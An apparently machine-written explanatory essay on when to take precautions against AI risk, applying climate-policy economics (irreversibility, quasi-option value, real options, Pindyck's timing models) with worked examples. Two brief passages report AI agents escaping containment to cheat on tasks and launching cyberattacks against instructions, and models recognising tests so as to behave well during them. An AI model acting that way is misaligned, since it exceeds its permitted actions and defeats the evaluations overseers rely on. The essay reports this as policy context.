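# Acting Now or Waiting for Evidence: Irreversibility, Option Value and Learning in the Timing of AI Precaution

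## The choice between acting now and waiting for evidence

The timing of precautions against catastrophic risk from advanced artificial intelligence is a problem in public policy and in the economics of decisions under uncertainty. A precaution is a costly measure taken before anyone has proved the danger, such as a rule, a slowdown or extra safety research. Governments and companies have to decide when to take such measures. Better evidence may arrive later, but they may be unable to reverse some of what happens in the meantime, which is the main reason the timing matters.

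The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, calls this problem for policymakers the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts early may entrench a rule that does not work or does harm. For example, a law could make approval depend on a fixed test, and a few years later every new system might pass it, dangerous or not. But waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

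Bengio and colleagues trace the dilemma to two causes. First, researchers cannot reliably predict what a new model will do, and tests before release are a poor guide to its behaviour afterwards. Second, developers hold information about training and internal safety problems that outsiders never see. Harms from AI-generated media are now well documented, whereas the case for dangers from future systems rests on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Yearly assessments also have trouble keeping up with the technology. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* why they were publishing an interim update to theirs.

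The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly established, warned in July 2026 that evidence might arrive too late for the decisions that needed it. The panel nevertheless judged this dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", and listed better tests, monitoring after release and incident reporting among the responses. At the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026).

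Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the February assessment and co-chairs the UN panel, has since argued openly for action. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, on 23 September 2026, he described AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) escaping containment to cheat on assigned tasks and launching cyberattacks against instructions. The February assessment had found that systems then lacked the capabilities for a real loss of control. Someone who favoured waiting in February can point out that seven months brought a good deal of evidence and no catastrophe, while someone who favoured acting can answer that the evidence came from the very behaviour that precautions exist to prevent. Both are right about the facts, so the dispute has to be settled on more general grounds than the latest incident.

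### The climate problem behind the theory

Much of the reasoning comes from climate economics. Greenhouse gases are a stock pollutant, meaning that the damage depends on how much has built up. This year's emissions add only a little to that amount. About half of an extra unit of carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for hundreds of years, and a substantial share stays much longer (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2018). The equipment that would reduce emissions also lasts a long time. A power plant runs for decades, and a company that builds the wrong one, or scraps a working one too soon, does not get the money back.

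The severity of climate damage is uncertain. In *The Curious Role of "Learning" in Climate Policy*, Webster (2000) described the resulting debate as a choice between cutting emissions now and waiting to learn more, with possible regret either way. Strict and costly controls may prove unnecessary if warming turns out mild, but if it turns out severe, people will wish they had started earlier.

One answer is that uncertainty is a reason to spend money on precaution. The economist Charles Manski, in Northwestern University's *US climate policy should be thought of more like insurance* (2026), points out that nobody would buy insurance if people could predict the future with certainty. It therefore makes no sense to demand proof before spending anything, but this doesn't settle when to spend. A householder who could get a reliable fire forecast next month, and who faced no risk until then, might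 sensibly wait to buy insurance.

The matching AI problem involves different decision-makers. Those closest to it are frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose systems, and the governments that might regulate them. Capability, meaning what a system is able to do, such as finding flaws in software or guiding laboratory work, grows from year to year. Greater capability brings benefits in medicine and science, and a precaution that slows it down will delay some of them. It also enables misuse, in which people use a system for harmful ends such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. And it may lead to loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it.

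The comparison with climate policy is weakest on speed. Atmospheric greenhouse gas concentrations respond to emissions over many decades, so a few years of delay change them only a little. AI capabilities can change a great deal in that time, so a wait that seems short in climate policy may be long for AI.

### The basic concepts, with numbers

Steps are irreversible to varying degrees: people can undo some only at great cost or after a long time, and others never. A company can withdraw a chatbot from its website in an afternoon, but it cannot recall a model once others have downloaded the weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. A sunk cost is one that nobody can recover if the decision later proves unnecessary. Economists usually advise people to ignore sunk costs they have already paid. When people are deciding whether to act now or wait, they have not yet paid the cost,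 and the chance of wasting it is a legitimate reason to hesitate.

Discounting means giving less weight to costs and benefits the further off they are. A loss of 100 in fifty years counts as about 23 today at a discount rate of 3 percent a year, and about 61 at 1 percent. Discounting favours putting off expense even if nobody will learn anything in the meantime, so it is a separate argument from the one that waiting brings knowledge.

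That second argument depends on anticipated learning, which means expecting, when we make one choice, that better information will arrive before a later choice. *Learning and climate change* (O'Neill, Crutzen and colleagues, 2006) defines learning as acquiring new information that changes our assessment of uncertainty. In the standard treatment, we revise the probability of a danger using Bayes' rule, which compares how likely the evidence would be if the danger were real with how likely it would be if it were not.

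Suppose, with invented figures, that a new kind of AI system has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. A test flags 80 percent of dangerous systems and, wrongly, 20 percent of safe ones. The test will flag the system with probability

0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.26,

and after a flag the chance of danger is 0.08 / 0.26, or about 31 percent. After a clean result it is 0.02 / 0.74, or about 3 percent. Weight the two by how likely each result is, and the average comes back to exactly 10 percent. The prospect of a test is therefore no reason, in itself, to think the system safer or more dangerous today.

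The value of a clean result depends on how well the test separates dangerous systems from safe ones. If dangerous systems learned to recognise the test and behave well during it, so that it flagged only 20 percent of them, the same share as for safe systems, a clean result would leave the probability of danger at 10 percent. This is a current concern because Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use.

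The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. If the rate is h a month, the probability of a catastrophe within n months is

1 − (1 − h)ⁿ.

With h = 0.01 and n = 12, this gives 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11 percent over a year. Adding up twelve monthly risks of 1 percent would give 12 percent, which is slightly too high because the later months count only if the earlier ones passed safely. Waiting ten years at the same monthly rate raises the total risk to about 70 percent.

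The value of information is how much knowing something before making a decision improves the decision's expected result. It is zero if no possible finding would change the choice. In *What is the Value of Scientific Knowledge?*, Nordhaus and Popp estimated this value for uncertainties about global warming.

In the example of the invented AI system, the precaution has a sunk cost of 10 and removes the danger completely, while a catastrophe costs 200. A dangerous system without the precaution has a hazard rate of 0.01 a month, so it eventually causes a catastrophe. A safe system has a hazard rate of zero. Without discounting, never taking the precaution has an expected cost of 0.10 × 200 = 20, and taking it at once costs 10. If the test result is available at the start, the best plan is to take the precaution after a flag and skip it after a clean result. This lowers the expected cost from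 10 to 6.6, so the value of the test is 3.4.

Now let the result arrive late, with the system running unprotected until then.

| Course of action | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Never take the precaution | 20 |
| Take the precaution at once | 10 |
| Decide on a test result available at the start | 6.6 |
| Wait one year for the test result | 8.3 |
| Wait two years for the test result | 9.9 |
| Wait three years for the test result | 11.2 |

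Waiting a year is better than acting at once, but waiting three years is worse, and the break-even point falls shortly after two years. Those rows differ only in the delay. Two people could agree on every probability in the example and still recommend opposite policies because they disagree about how quickly the laboratory will report. The result is also fragile, since discounting would make waiting look better and a higher hazard rate would make it look worse.

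### Act-then-learn and the two meanings of learn-then-act

*Quasi-option value and climate policy choices* (Ha-Duong, 1998) distinguishes climate policy models by when the uncertainty disappears. In an act-then-learn model, the planner chooses a near-term course while uncertain and can revise it after learning the truth. In a learn-then-act model, the planner knows the truth before making any choice. In a never-learn model, the planner has to work with averages throughout. The expected value of perfect information is the difference in expected cost between act-then-learn and learn-then-act.

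The "act" in an act-then-learn model is the near-term choice, which may be a strict limit, a cheap preparatory measure or nothing at all. The model is used to find the best option. Often this is a hedging strategy, a near-term course that does tolerably well however the uncertainty resolves. In a 1996 passage that Ha-Duong quotes, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change similarly described its task as selecting a prudent strategy and adjusting it as new information comes in.

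"Learn-then-act" has two meanings. For modellers, it is a benchmark, an imaginary situation in which knowledge arrives immediately and for free. Nobody recommends this as a policy because it is impossible. In policy debate, the term refers to a real proposal to postpone action until the evidence arrives. O'Neill and colleagues observed in 2006 that this view remained influential in climate politics, although they reported a clear consensus among researchers that the prospect of learning did not justify postponing emissions cuts.

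The example shows how much the two meanings can differ. If perfect knowledge is available at the start, the expected cost is only 1, because the planner pays 10 in the one case out of ten where the system is dangerous. If the same knowledge arrives after three years of unprotected running, the expected cost is 6.8. Using the first figure to defend postponement ignores the hazard during the wait. In this case postponement is still better than paying 10 at once, but counting that hazard reduces the expected gain from 9 to 3.2.

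### What decides the timing

Webster showed that expecting to know more later does not necessarily mean people should do less now. He compared the best first step for a planner who will know the truth before a second decision with the best first step for one who will still be uncertain then. The two differ only if today's action changes the marginal costs or damages of the later decision, that is, what one further unit of emissions will then cost. If it does, the expectation of learning can make either more or less restraint now the better choice.

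The choice between acting now and waiting depends first on which effects of the danger, and of the precaution itself, people will be unable to undo. Economists use the term quasi-option value for the extra value of keeping a choice open that comes only from being able to use later information. The choice also depends on what the evidence could reveal and whether any likely finding would change the decision. A test that dangerous systems pass as easily as safe ones does not justify any delay. How soon the evidence will arrive matters just as much, as the table shows.

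How the planner learns also matters. Some knowledge comes with time and research, however widely the technology is used, but some comes only from building or using it. In the second case, the planner can get the evidence only by running the risk, so a pause stops both. Finally, the planner must still be able to act on what it learns. The example assumed that the precaution would still be available after three years at the same price of 10. If by then a rival has deployed the same kind of system, or thousands of people have copies of it, the planner may learn the truth too late to act on it.

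## Why an irreversible step makes waiting valuable

Waiting can preserve a planner's ability to act on what it learns later. In the 1970s, economists began to work out the value of that ability, mostly for decisions about land. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, give the example of a government considering a canal through Everglades National Park. Building the canal would permanently damage the park's ecology, but if the government puts it off, it can still build next year. Going ahead whenever the benefits exceed the costs ignores this difference, so McDonald and Siegel conclude that the benefits should exceed the costs by some margin before work starts.

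The original argument comes from Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), which responded in part to a complaint that studies of pollution treated uncertain damage as though it were known. The economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year and called it the irreversibility effect.

### A system that may be harmful

The reasoning carries over to an AI system. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company could use a new system in two periods, this year and next. The technology is safe with probability 0.8, in which case deployment yields 10 per period. Otherwise it is harmful, and deployment yields −30 per period. The average is

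0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 per period.

Research between the two periods will reveal the truth, whether or not anyone is using the system. Deployment is irreversible, as when a developer publishes the weights, so a system deployed this year stays in use next year. Next year's outcomes count as much as this year's.

Deploying at once is worth 2 + 2 = 4. Holding back this year and then deploying without knowing whether the system is safe is worth 2. Holding back, learning whether it is safe and deploying only if it is safe is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. The table also includes the case in which the company could withdraw the system for free after the first period.

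| First-period choice | Company can use the new information | Company cannot use it |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 8 | 2 |
| Deploy, irreversibly | 4 | 4 |
| Deploy, with free withdrawal | 10 | 4 |

The quasi-option value is the advantage of holding back when the company can use later information, minus that advantage when it cannot:

(8 − 4) − (2 − 4) = 4 + 2 = 6.

The 6 is the expected loss that the company avoids next year by holding back, which is the 0.2 chance that the system is harmful multiplied by the loss of 30 it would cause in that period. Only a company that has held back can avoid this loss. Waiting gives up an average benefit of 2 this year, so the net gain is 4. Ben Bernanke stated the general rule in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1983), which is that an investor should commit only when the cost of deferring exceeds the expected value of the information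 gained by waiting.

If the company can withdraw the system, it should deploy at once. It earns 2 on average this year, learns whether the system is safe, and keeps it next year only if it is, for an expected total of 2 + 8 = 10. Waiting is then worse by 2 whether or not the information arrives, so the quasi-option value is (8 − 10) − (2 − 4) = 0. The research is equally good and arrives at the same time in both versions, so waiting was better in the first only because deployment was irreversible.

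Most real cases lie in between. If withdrawal costs c, deploying at once is worth 10 − 0.2c, because the company pays c only if the system turns out harmful. Waiting is better once c exceeds 10. When c is 30, withdrawing costs as much as leaving the harmful system running, so deploying at once is worth 4 again.

### The definition, and why risk aversion is not needed

The notation is that of W. Michael Hanemann, who analysed the concept in *Information and the concept of option value* (1989). Write V̂ for the value of a first-period choice when the planner can use later information and V* for its value when it cannot, with 0 for holding back and 1 for deploying. Then

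quasi-option value = [V̂(0) − V̂(1)] − [V*(0) − V*(1)].

If deployment is irreversible, a planner that has deployed cannot use information that arrives later, so V̂(1) equals V*(1). The formula then reduces to V̂(0) − V*(0), which is 8 − 2 = 6 in the example.

This quantity is never negative. With information, the planner picks the better action in each case and averages the results. Without it, the planner averages first and then picks one action for every case. For any uncertain payoff X from deploying in the second period,

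E[max(X, 0)] ≥ max(E[X], 0),

where E stands for the average. This is an instance of Jensen's inequality, but the reason is simple: a planner that receives information can always ignore it, so having it cannot make the best plan worse.

The case for waiting does not require the planner to dislike risk. Every figure in the example is a plain average, so a planner indifferent between a certain 4 and a gamble averaging 4 would still hold back. Environmental economists also have an older concept of option value, which does come from risk aversion and can be positive or negative, as Fisher (1997) notes in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. Many people would give extra weight to avoiding an AI catastrophe. That is a further reason for restraint, but the argument from quasi-option value does not depend on it.

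Deploying at once can still be the better choice when the quasi-option value is positive. Suppose the harmful system yields −15 per period instead of −30. The average rises to 5, deploying at once is worth 10, and waiting to learn is still worth 8. The quasi-option value is 8 − 5 = 3, but the company should deploy. Arrow and Fisher also said that an irreversible action may still be worth taking.

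The economist A. Myrick Freeman argued in 1984 that quasi-option value need not be positive. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) replied in *Quasi-Option Value* that he had confused it with the net benefit of holding back. In the example with the smaller loss, quasi-option value is 3, while the net benefit of holding back is 8 − 10 = −2. Fisher and Hanemann suggest thinking of quasi-option value as a notional tax on the irreversible choice. In the original example, a planner that ignores future information would deploy, because 4 is more than 2. A tax of 6 on deployment changes the comparison to −2 against 2, so the same planner correctly holds back.

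### Positive expected value is not enough

Companies face the same problem when they decide whether to sink money into a factory. The textbook rule is to invest if the net present value is positive, meaning that expected receipts, discounted to today, exceed the cost. Dixit and Pindyck (1994), in *Investment under Uncertainty*, set out the alternative now known as real options theory. A company that could invest later holds something like a call option on a share, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy it at a fixed price. Investing uses up that option, so its value is part of the cost of investing.

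Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives an example with a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year for ever, at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 percent, building now has a net present value of $300. If the company waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, the value today is

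0.5 × (1,650 − 800) / 1.1 ≈ $386.

Building now is profitable on average, but waiting is worth $86 more. If the factory cost less than $642, the company should build now, because the lost year of sales would outweigh the protection against a low price.

Volatility raises the value of waiting because the company can choose not to build if the price falls. If the two possible prices were $175 and $25, with the same average as before, building now would still be worth $300, but waiting would be worth about $511, because the company would earn more at the higher price and would not build at the lower one. With prices of $110 and $90, the company would build in either case, so waiting a year would only reduce the value from $300 to $273. Likewise, changing the payoffs in the deployment example from +10 and −30 to +20 and −70 would leave the average at 2 but raise the quasi-option value from 6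 to 14.

McDonald and Siegel had already solved a version in which the value of the project keeps fluctuating and the company can invest whenever it likes. It should wait until the value reaches

V* = I × β / (β − 1),

where I is the cost and β is a number greater than 1 that falls as volatility rises. (This V* is a threshold, not the V* of Hanemann's formula.) Take an interest rate of 4 percent and suppose that waiting forgoes income worth 4 percent of the project's value a year. If the standard deviation of yearly changes in value is 20 percent, β is 2, and the company should wait until the project is worth twice what it costs. At 30 percent it should wait for about 2.8 times the cost. These results, too, hold for a company with no aversion to risk.

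In the deployment example, acting now can likewise be profitable on average but worse than waiting. Let p be the probability that the system is safe. Deployment is profitable on average if p is above 0.75, but it beats waiting only if p is above 6/7, or about 0.86. The assumed 0.8 lies between the two. Quasi-option value changes the decision only in this range. At 0.7, deployment loses money on average even without considering quasi-option value, and at 0.9, quasi-option value is too small to justify delay. The range widens the longer the commitment lasts. If the system would run for ten periods and its safety still became known after one, deploying at once would require p to be above 30/31, or about 0.97.

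Companies deciding whether to adopt AI face this calculation too. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) compares deploying at once, waiting, and paying for a limited pilot, when capabilities are still improving and the deployment cost is sunk. As in Pindyck's factory, a positive net present value does not by itself justify committing. But the payoffs in such a model are the firm's own profits, so if part of the −30 falls on other people, a firm that applies the theory correctly will still wait less often than a planner who counts everyone's losses. Precautions also have sunk costs, so the theory can favour delaying them too.

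### Two measures of option value

The Dixit-Pindyck option value is the best result when the planner may decide now or later, minus the best result when it must decide now or never. In the deployment example this is 8 − 4 = 4, whereas the quasi-option value is 6. Fisher argued in 1997 that the two concepts were formally equivalent. Fisher's proof cancels terms that are equal if a planner expecting no information would also hold back from deploying, but in this example that planner would deploy, so the terms do not cancel.

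Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, worked out the exact relation. Quasi-option value is the value of learning, given that the planner has held back. The Dixit-Pindyck value is the net gain from being able to postpone the decision when information is coming. To connect them, Traeger adds a "simple option value", which is what the chance to deploy later would be worth without any new information. Here it is 2. The net present value of deploying now is 4, and the planner should hold back if

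quasi-option value + simple option value > net present value,

which is true because 6 + 2 > 4. The left side exceeds the right by 4, and that is the Dixit-Pindyck value. (If deploying at once were the better choice, the Dixit-Pindyck value would be zero, since nobody has to use an option.)

Waiting is the better choice under both methods, but confusing them leads to mistakes. Any positive Dixit-Pindyck value is a reason to postpone, because it already accounts for the benefit of acting now. Someone who compared that 4 with the net present value of 4 would wrongly conclude that acting and waiting were equally good.

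Adding quasi-option value to the benefits of waiting is also a mistake in an analysis that has already compared 8 with 4. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, quotes Freeman and colleagues' point that a planner who already knows the best sequence of decisions has no reason to calculate quasi-option value.

Estimates of the size of option value vary widely. *Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) considers a wild relative of corn that grows in a remote part of Mexico and that plant breeders might use to breed a perennial crop. Using partly hypothetical figures, it puts the expected future benefits of developing the land at $3.1 billion and those of preserving it at under $0.8 billion. Even so, the option value was $328 million, so development would be worth starting only if its present benefits exceeded those of preservation by at least that much.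 In a study of Costa Rican forests described in the OECD chapter, however, quasi-option value mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how much the forest is worth to the rest of the world. For AI, the equivalent questions are how likely and how large the harm is, and disagreement about them can easily matter more than any adjustment for option value.

### When waiting gains nothing

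Waiting has a quasi-option value only if a choice will remain later. A company that has to deploy now or never should deploy in the example, since deploying is worth 4 and never deploying is worth nothing. The information must also arrive before the later choice. If the research took three years and the company had to make its second decision after one, it would have to decide without the answer, so holding back would be worth 2 and the quasi-option value would be zero. The OECD chapter makes the same point about ignorance that nobody can resolve, where delay achieves nothing. All the figures so far also assume that the research gives its answer whether or not anyone deploys. That assumption fails for information that comes only from use. The example also treats deployment as all or nothing, and Hanemann found that some of the conclusions need changing when the planner can choose how much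 to develop.

The information must also be able to change the decision. Suppose the research produces only an imperfect test result, as in the earlier example. Deploying at once is worth 4 in every row of this table.

| Harmful systems flagged | Safe systems flagged | Value of holding back | Quasi-option value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 8 | 6 |
| 80% | 20% | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| 60% | 40% | 2.4 | 0.4 |
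| 50% | 40% | 2 | 0 |

With the earlier example's rates of 80 and 20 percent, waiting is still worthwhile. The third test has some value, but not enough to make up for the benefit lost in the first period. The last test is informative because it flags harmful systems more often than safe ones. But even after a flag, deployment would be slightly beneficial on average, so the company would deploy whatever the result.

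## Two irreversibilities that pull in opposite directions

In the deployment example, the risky step was the one the company could not undo, so waiting was also the careful choice. But a precaution can be hard to undo too. A power company that installs scrubbers, which remove sulphur from its smoke, cannot get the money back if acid rain turns out to do little harm. If it waits for better evidence, it keeps the money, but the lakes go on acidifying.

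Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, analysed both problems together. The sunk cost of a policy is a reason to delay it, while lasting damage is a reason to act early, because early action brings a "sunk benefit", Pindyck's term for the permanent harm it prevents. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis only compares a policy's expected benefits with its expected costs, so it leaves out both effects. It makes early adoption look too attractive by ignoring the sunk cost, and too unattractive by ignoring the lasting damage. Both effects come from uncertainty, since a planner who knew the future would have nothing to regret, so uncertainty alone does not show which effect is larger.

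### A safety rule with a sunk cost

Suppose, with invented figures, that a government could impose a safety rule on AI developers in either of two periods. The rule has an unrecoverable cost of 5 and prevents all new harm from then on. The danger is real with probability 0.3, in which case each period without the rule causes harm of 10. After the first period, research reveals whether the danger is real. Future costs and harms are not discounted.

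Acting now costs 5 and never acting costs 0.3 × 20 = 6, so ordinary analysis favours the rule. Waiting for the answer costs

0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.5,

which is better than either. Compared with acting now, waiting saves the 5 in seven cases out of ten, which is worth 3.5, and allows expected harm of 3.

Suppose that half of the first period's harm recurs in the second, whatever the government does by then. The expected loss from waiting is then 0.3 × (10 + 5) + 0.3 × 5 = 6.0, while the loss from acting now is still 5. The government should therefore act now, even though its probabilities, rule and research are the same as before. Acting now is better whenever more than a sixth of the harm recurs.

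*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) compares ending emissions of a pollutant now with waiting ten years to decide. The policy would end emissions of 300,000 tons a year at a sunk cost of $2 billion. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year, and in ten years people will learn whether the figure is $10 or $30 from then on, with equal probability. The pollutant decays at 2 percent a year and the discount rate is 4 percent. By ordinary analysis, acting now has a net benefit of $0.5 billion. But waiting is better by $87 million, because it saves an expected $1.330 billion in policy costs and causes only $1.243 billion of extra damage. If the pollutant decays at 1 percent instead, the extra damage rises to $1.492 billion, and acting now is better by $162 million.

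Greater uncertainty, by contrast, favors waiting. When Pindyck widened the two possible damage figures to $0 and $40, keeping the average at $20, waiting became better by $341 million even with the slower decay. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle". For a given average, the value of waiting depends on how much people would regret an early policy if the damage turned out to be small, not on how bad the worst case might be.

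This result seems strange to anyone worried about rare catastrophes, and the rule example shows how strong it is. In the last two rows of the table, the danger is a third as likely and three times as bad, so the average harm is unchanged.

| Probability and harm per period | Share of first-period harm that recurs | Act now | Wait | Never act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 10 | None | 5 | 4.5 | 6 |
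| 0.3 and 10 | Half | 5 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| 0.1 and 30 | None | 5 | 3.5 | 6 |
| 0.1 and 30 | Half | 5 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

A rarer but worse danger strengthens the case for waiting, because the government is more likely to find that spending the 5 would have been a waste. But if all of the first period's harm recurs, the loss from waiting is at least 6 however rare the danger is, so acting now is always better. A catastrophe that nobody can repair is closest to that case.

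### The adoption threshold

Pindyck's 1998 model lets the society act at any time. The damage per ton fluctuates from year to year, and the society should adopt the policy when that damage reaches

θ* = [γ / (γ − 1)] × k × r × (r + δ).

Here k is the cost of permanently ending one ton of yearly emissions, r is the discount rate, δ is the decay rate of the pollutant, and γ, like β in McDonald and Siegel's formula, is a number above 1 that falls as volatility rises. This version assumes that the damage per ton has no trend and that all emissions enter the environment. Without the fraction in brackets, the formula gives the ordinary cost-benefit threshold.

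With k at $6,667 and the same rates as before, the ordinary threshold is $16 per ton. If the damage per ton has a yearly volatility of 20 percent, γ is 2, which doubles the threshold to $32. The current $20 is high enough to justify adopting the policy under ordinary analysis, but not under Pindyck's rule, which favors waiting. The next table changes one figure at a time.

| Change | Threshold per ton |
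|---|---|
| None | $32 |
| Decay rate of 1 percent | $27 |
| No decay at all | $21 |
| Volatility of 40 percent | $60 |
| Discount rate of 2 percent | $14 |
| Discount rate of 6 percent | $57 |

Slower decay makes the damage last longer and lowers the threshold, but the threshold stays slightly above $20 even for a pollutant that never decays. A discount rate of 2 percent would justify adopting the policy at once. Changing the discount rate by one percentage point moves the threshold about as much as changing volatility by ten points. Pindyck still thought volatility deserved more attention, because economists disagree over a fairly narrow range of discount rates and most cost-benefit studies assume no volatility.

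*Solving optimal timing problems in environmental economics* (Balikcioglu, Fackler and Pindyck, 2011) corrected errors in the published formulas of both papers. The $32 threshold still holds. *A remark on R.S. Pindyck* finds the 1998 model's error in the version where damage rises with the square of the pollutant stock, and gives a full proof for the simpler version used here.

In this model, greater uncertainty always means more delay. Pindyck's reason is that adopting the policy commits society to a whole future path of lower emissions, whereas waiting another month adds only that month's emissions. Saphores and Carr, in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, found instead that the effect depends on the type and amount of uncertainty. For AI, it is doubtful that a month's delay matters so little, since a developer could publish a dangerous model's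 weights within that month.

### When each constraint binds

An irreversible step affects today's decision only if it might prevent people from doing what they will later want to do. *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck 2006) applies this test to greenhouse gases. People can stop emitting, but they cannot easily remove what they have already emitted. Suppose damage proves severe and the best amount of gas in the atmosphere is 100 units. If 80 units remain from earlier emissions, people can still emit 20 more. If 120 remain, they would want to remove 20 and could not easily do so. A planner who thinks the second outcome plausible should emit less today.

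Another, weaker effect does not depend on reaching zero. If large cuts cost disproportionately more than small ones, a planner may cut a little now to avoid a much more expensive cut later.

A planner who has invested in abatement capital, the equipment that reduces emissions, would like to turn it back into money after learning that warming is mild, but the investment can't be reversed. The planner could want this in any mild outcome, but would want negative emissions only in a severe one. *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) develops the theory of this conflict between emitting too much today and investing too much in equipment that may go to waste. In its two-period model, either effect can dominate, depending on how quickly the gas decays compared with how quickly the equipment wears out, and on how much good the cuts are expected to do.

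Kolstad's other paper of that year, *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* (1996), compared the size of the two effects numerically. It adapted DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy, so that a planner gradually learns whether warming is a big problem or a small one. Over 20 periods of ten years, only the sunk capital made a noticeable difference. Warming builds up so slowly in the model that a planner who gets bad news can always respond by cutting emissions a little further. The prospect of learning therefore favoured slightly weaker controls at first. In a later survey, Kolstad and Toman repeated that conclusion but acknowledged that economists had reached no consensus.

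Kolstad had treated capital as sunk if it wore out slowly. Narain and Fisher (2000), in *The Optimal Control of a Stock Pollutant with Sunk Capital*, argued instead that capital is sunk to the extent that its owner cannot convert it to another use. A computing cluster bought for safety tests may last for years, but a company that no longer needs the tests can use it for something else, so its cost is only partly sunk. Nobody can recover the benefits lost when a useful medical system is delayed by a year. Using their definition and a risk of catastrophe that grows with the pollutant stock, Narain and Fisher found that the build-up of the pollutant mattered more than the sunk capital, but the planner in their model never learns anything. When they later used a two-period model with learning and figures from DICE, the sunk capital had a much larger effect than the pollutant build-up.

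Pindyck's 2006 review concludes that the net effect is "model-specific". Studies that leave out catastrophes tend to favour waiting, while those that include them can favour early action, but only if the hazard rate rises strongly with the amount of pollutant. In a model by Clarke and Reed, a constant hazard rate makes it sensible to pollute more, since the catastrophe will eventually happen regardless. The case for an AI slowdown similarly depends on how strongly the hazard rate rises with the capabilities the slowdown would hold back. Someone who expects a slowdown to leave the hazard rate unchanged has no reason to incur its sunk cost, even if the catastrophe would be permanent.

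### The real-options case against early AI laws

In *The Value of Waiting*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Rinehart (2025) applies the sunk-cost side of the theory to AI legislation. Rinehart compares a regulator to a company that could invest now or later. The regulator can use its authority now or hold it until it sees which problems arise. Passing a law early gives up some of that flexibility, so a new rule's immediate net benefits are not enough to justify it. Rinehart is especially wary of hurried state laws.

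Critics object that the risks are too great for this. Rinehart replies that the US government already has more than 500 AI-relevant regulations, standards and other governance documents, as well as powers over consumer protection and product recalls. This argument has some force. If existing law already prevented a third of the harm in the rule example, the loss from waiting would fall from 4.5 to 3.5. Even if half of the remaining first-period harm recurred, the loss would be 4.5, compared with 5 for acting now.

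But a recall works only on a product that somebody can take back. For existential risks, the risks of human extinction or permanent ruin, Rinehart says that "detection is more important than prevention". That is hard to accept. In the example, waiting lets the government detect the harm, but detection is enough only when the harm stops once the rule begins. No later rule can repair an existential catastrophe, so detection would have to come early enough for someone to prevent it.

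Gibson and Tang, at Harvard Kennedy School, also propose treating AI regulation as an investment with real options, but they give different advice. They think policymakers can reasonably err on the side of caution, given the possibility of near-existential harm, and keep reviewing the rules as evidence comes in. Their options include delaying a rule and expanding, revising or abandoning one already in force, whereas Rinehart mostly emphasizes delay. A government that could easily abandon a mistaken rule would lose much less flexibility by adopting it.

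### Expiry dates and the cost of inaction

A statute can be written to expire unless lawmakers renew it. Suppose the rule's cost of 5 is split evenly over two periods, and the rule expires after the first. Adopting it now and renewing it only if the danger is real has an expected cost of 2.5 + 0.3 × 2.5 = 3.25. The expected cost of waiting also falls, to 3 + 0.3 × 2.5 = 3.75, but acting now is better. Because the government no longer has to commit to both periods, it need only compare the first period's cost of 2.5 with the expected harm of 3.

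In the two-period pollution model, Pindyck similarly found that acting now would be better by $98 million if society could recover 90 percent of the policy's cost by reversing it after ten years. Acting now would be better only if the recoverable share were above about 75 percent. Kolstad's *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* also suggests that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one because it preserves flexibility.

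An expiry date saves only the costs that people have not yet paid, and it cannot bring back a year of delayed benefits. Pindyck points out that companies that expect a rule to lapse will put off long-term spending on compliance. This delay reduces waste if the rule proves unnecessary, but it may also reduce protection if the spending was for testing or security. Lawmakers may also renew a poor rule out of habit. Pindyck regarded long commitments as common in environmental policy, citing the Clean Air Act.

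Waiting also creates commitments, because companies design products and sign contracts on the assumption that there won't be a rule, and a later rule has to disrupt those plans. The original example, with no recurring harm, assumes that the rule still costs 5 in the second period. If the cost rises above about 6.7, acting now is better, even though the research still gives a perfect answer. The chance to act may also disappear. Chen, Funke and Glanemann, in *Time is Running Out*, added a limited window for action to a real-options model of the 2°C climate target. They found that the deadline could shift the decision towards low-carbon investment, but high uncertainty about the climate could still hold the policy back.

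## Which AI decisions can be undone, and how fast

Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how hard each alternative is to undo. If "irreversible" only means that lost time can't be recovered, it applies to every precaution and every deployment, so it can't help anyone choose between them. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that time is linear, so someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working can't get those hours back, and a five-year delay to drilling for oil in Alaska is an irreversible loss too.

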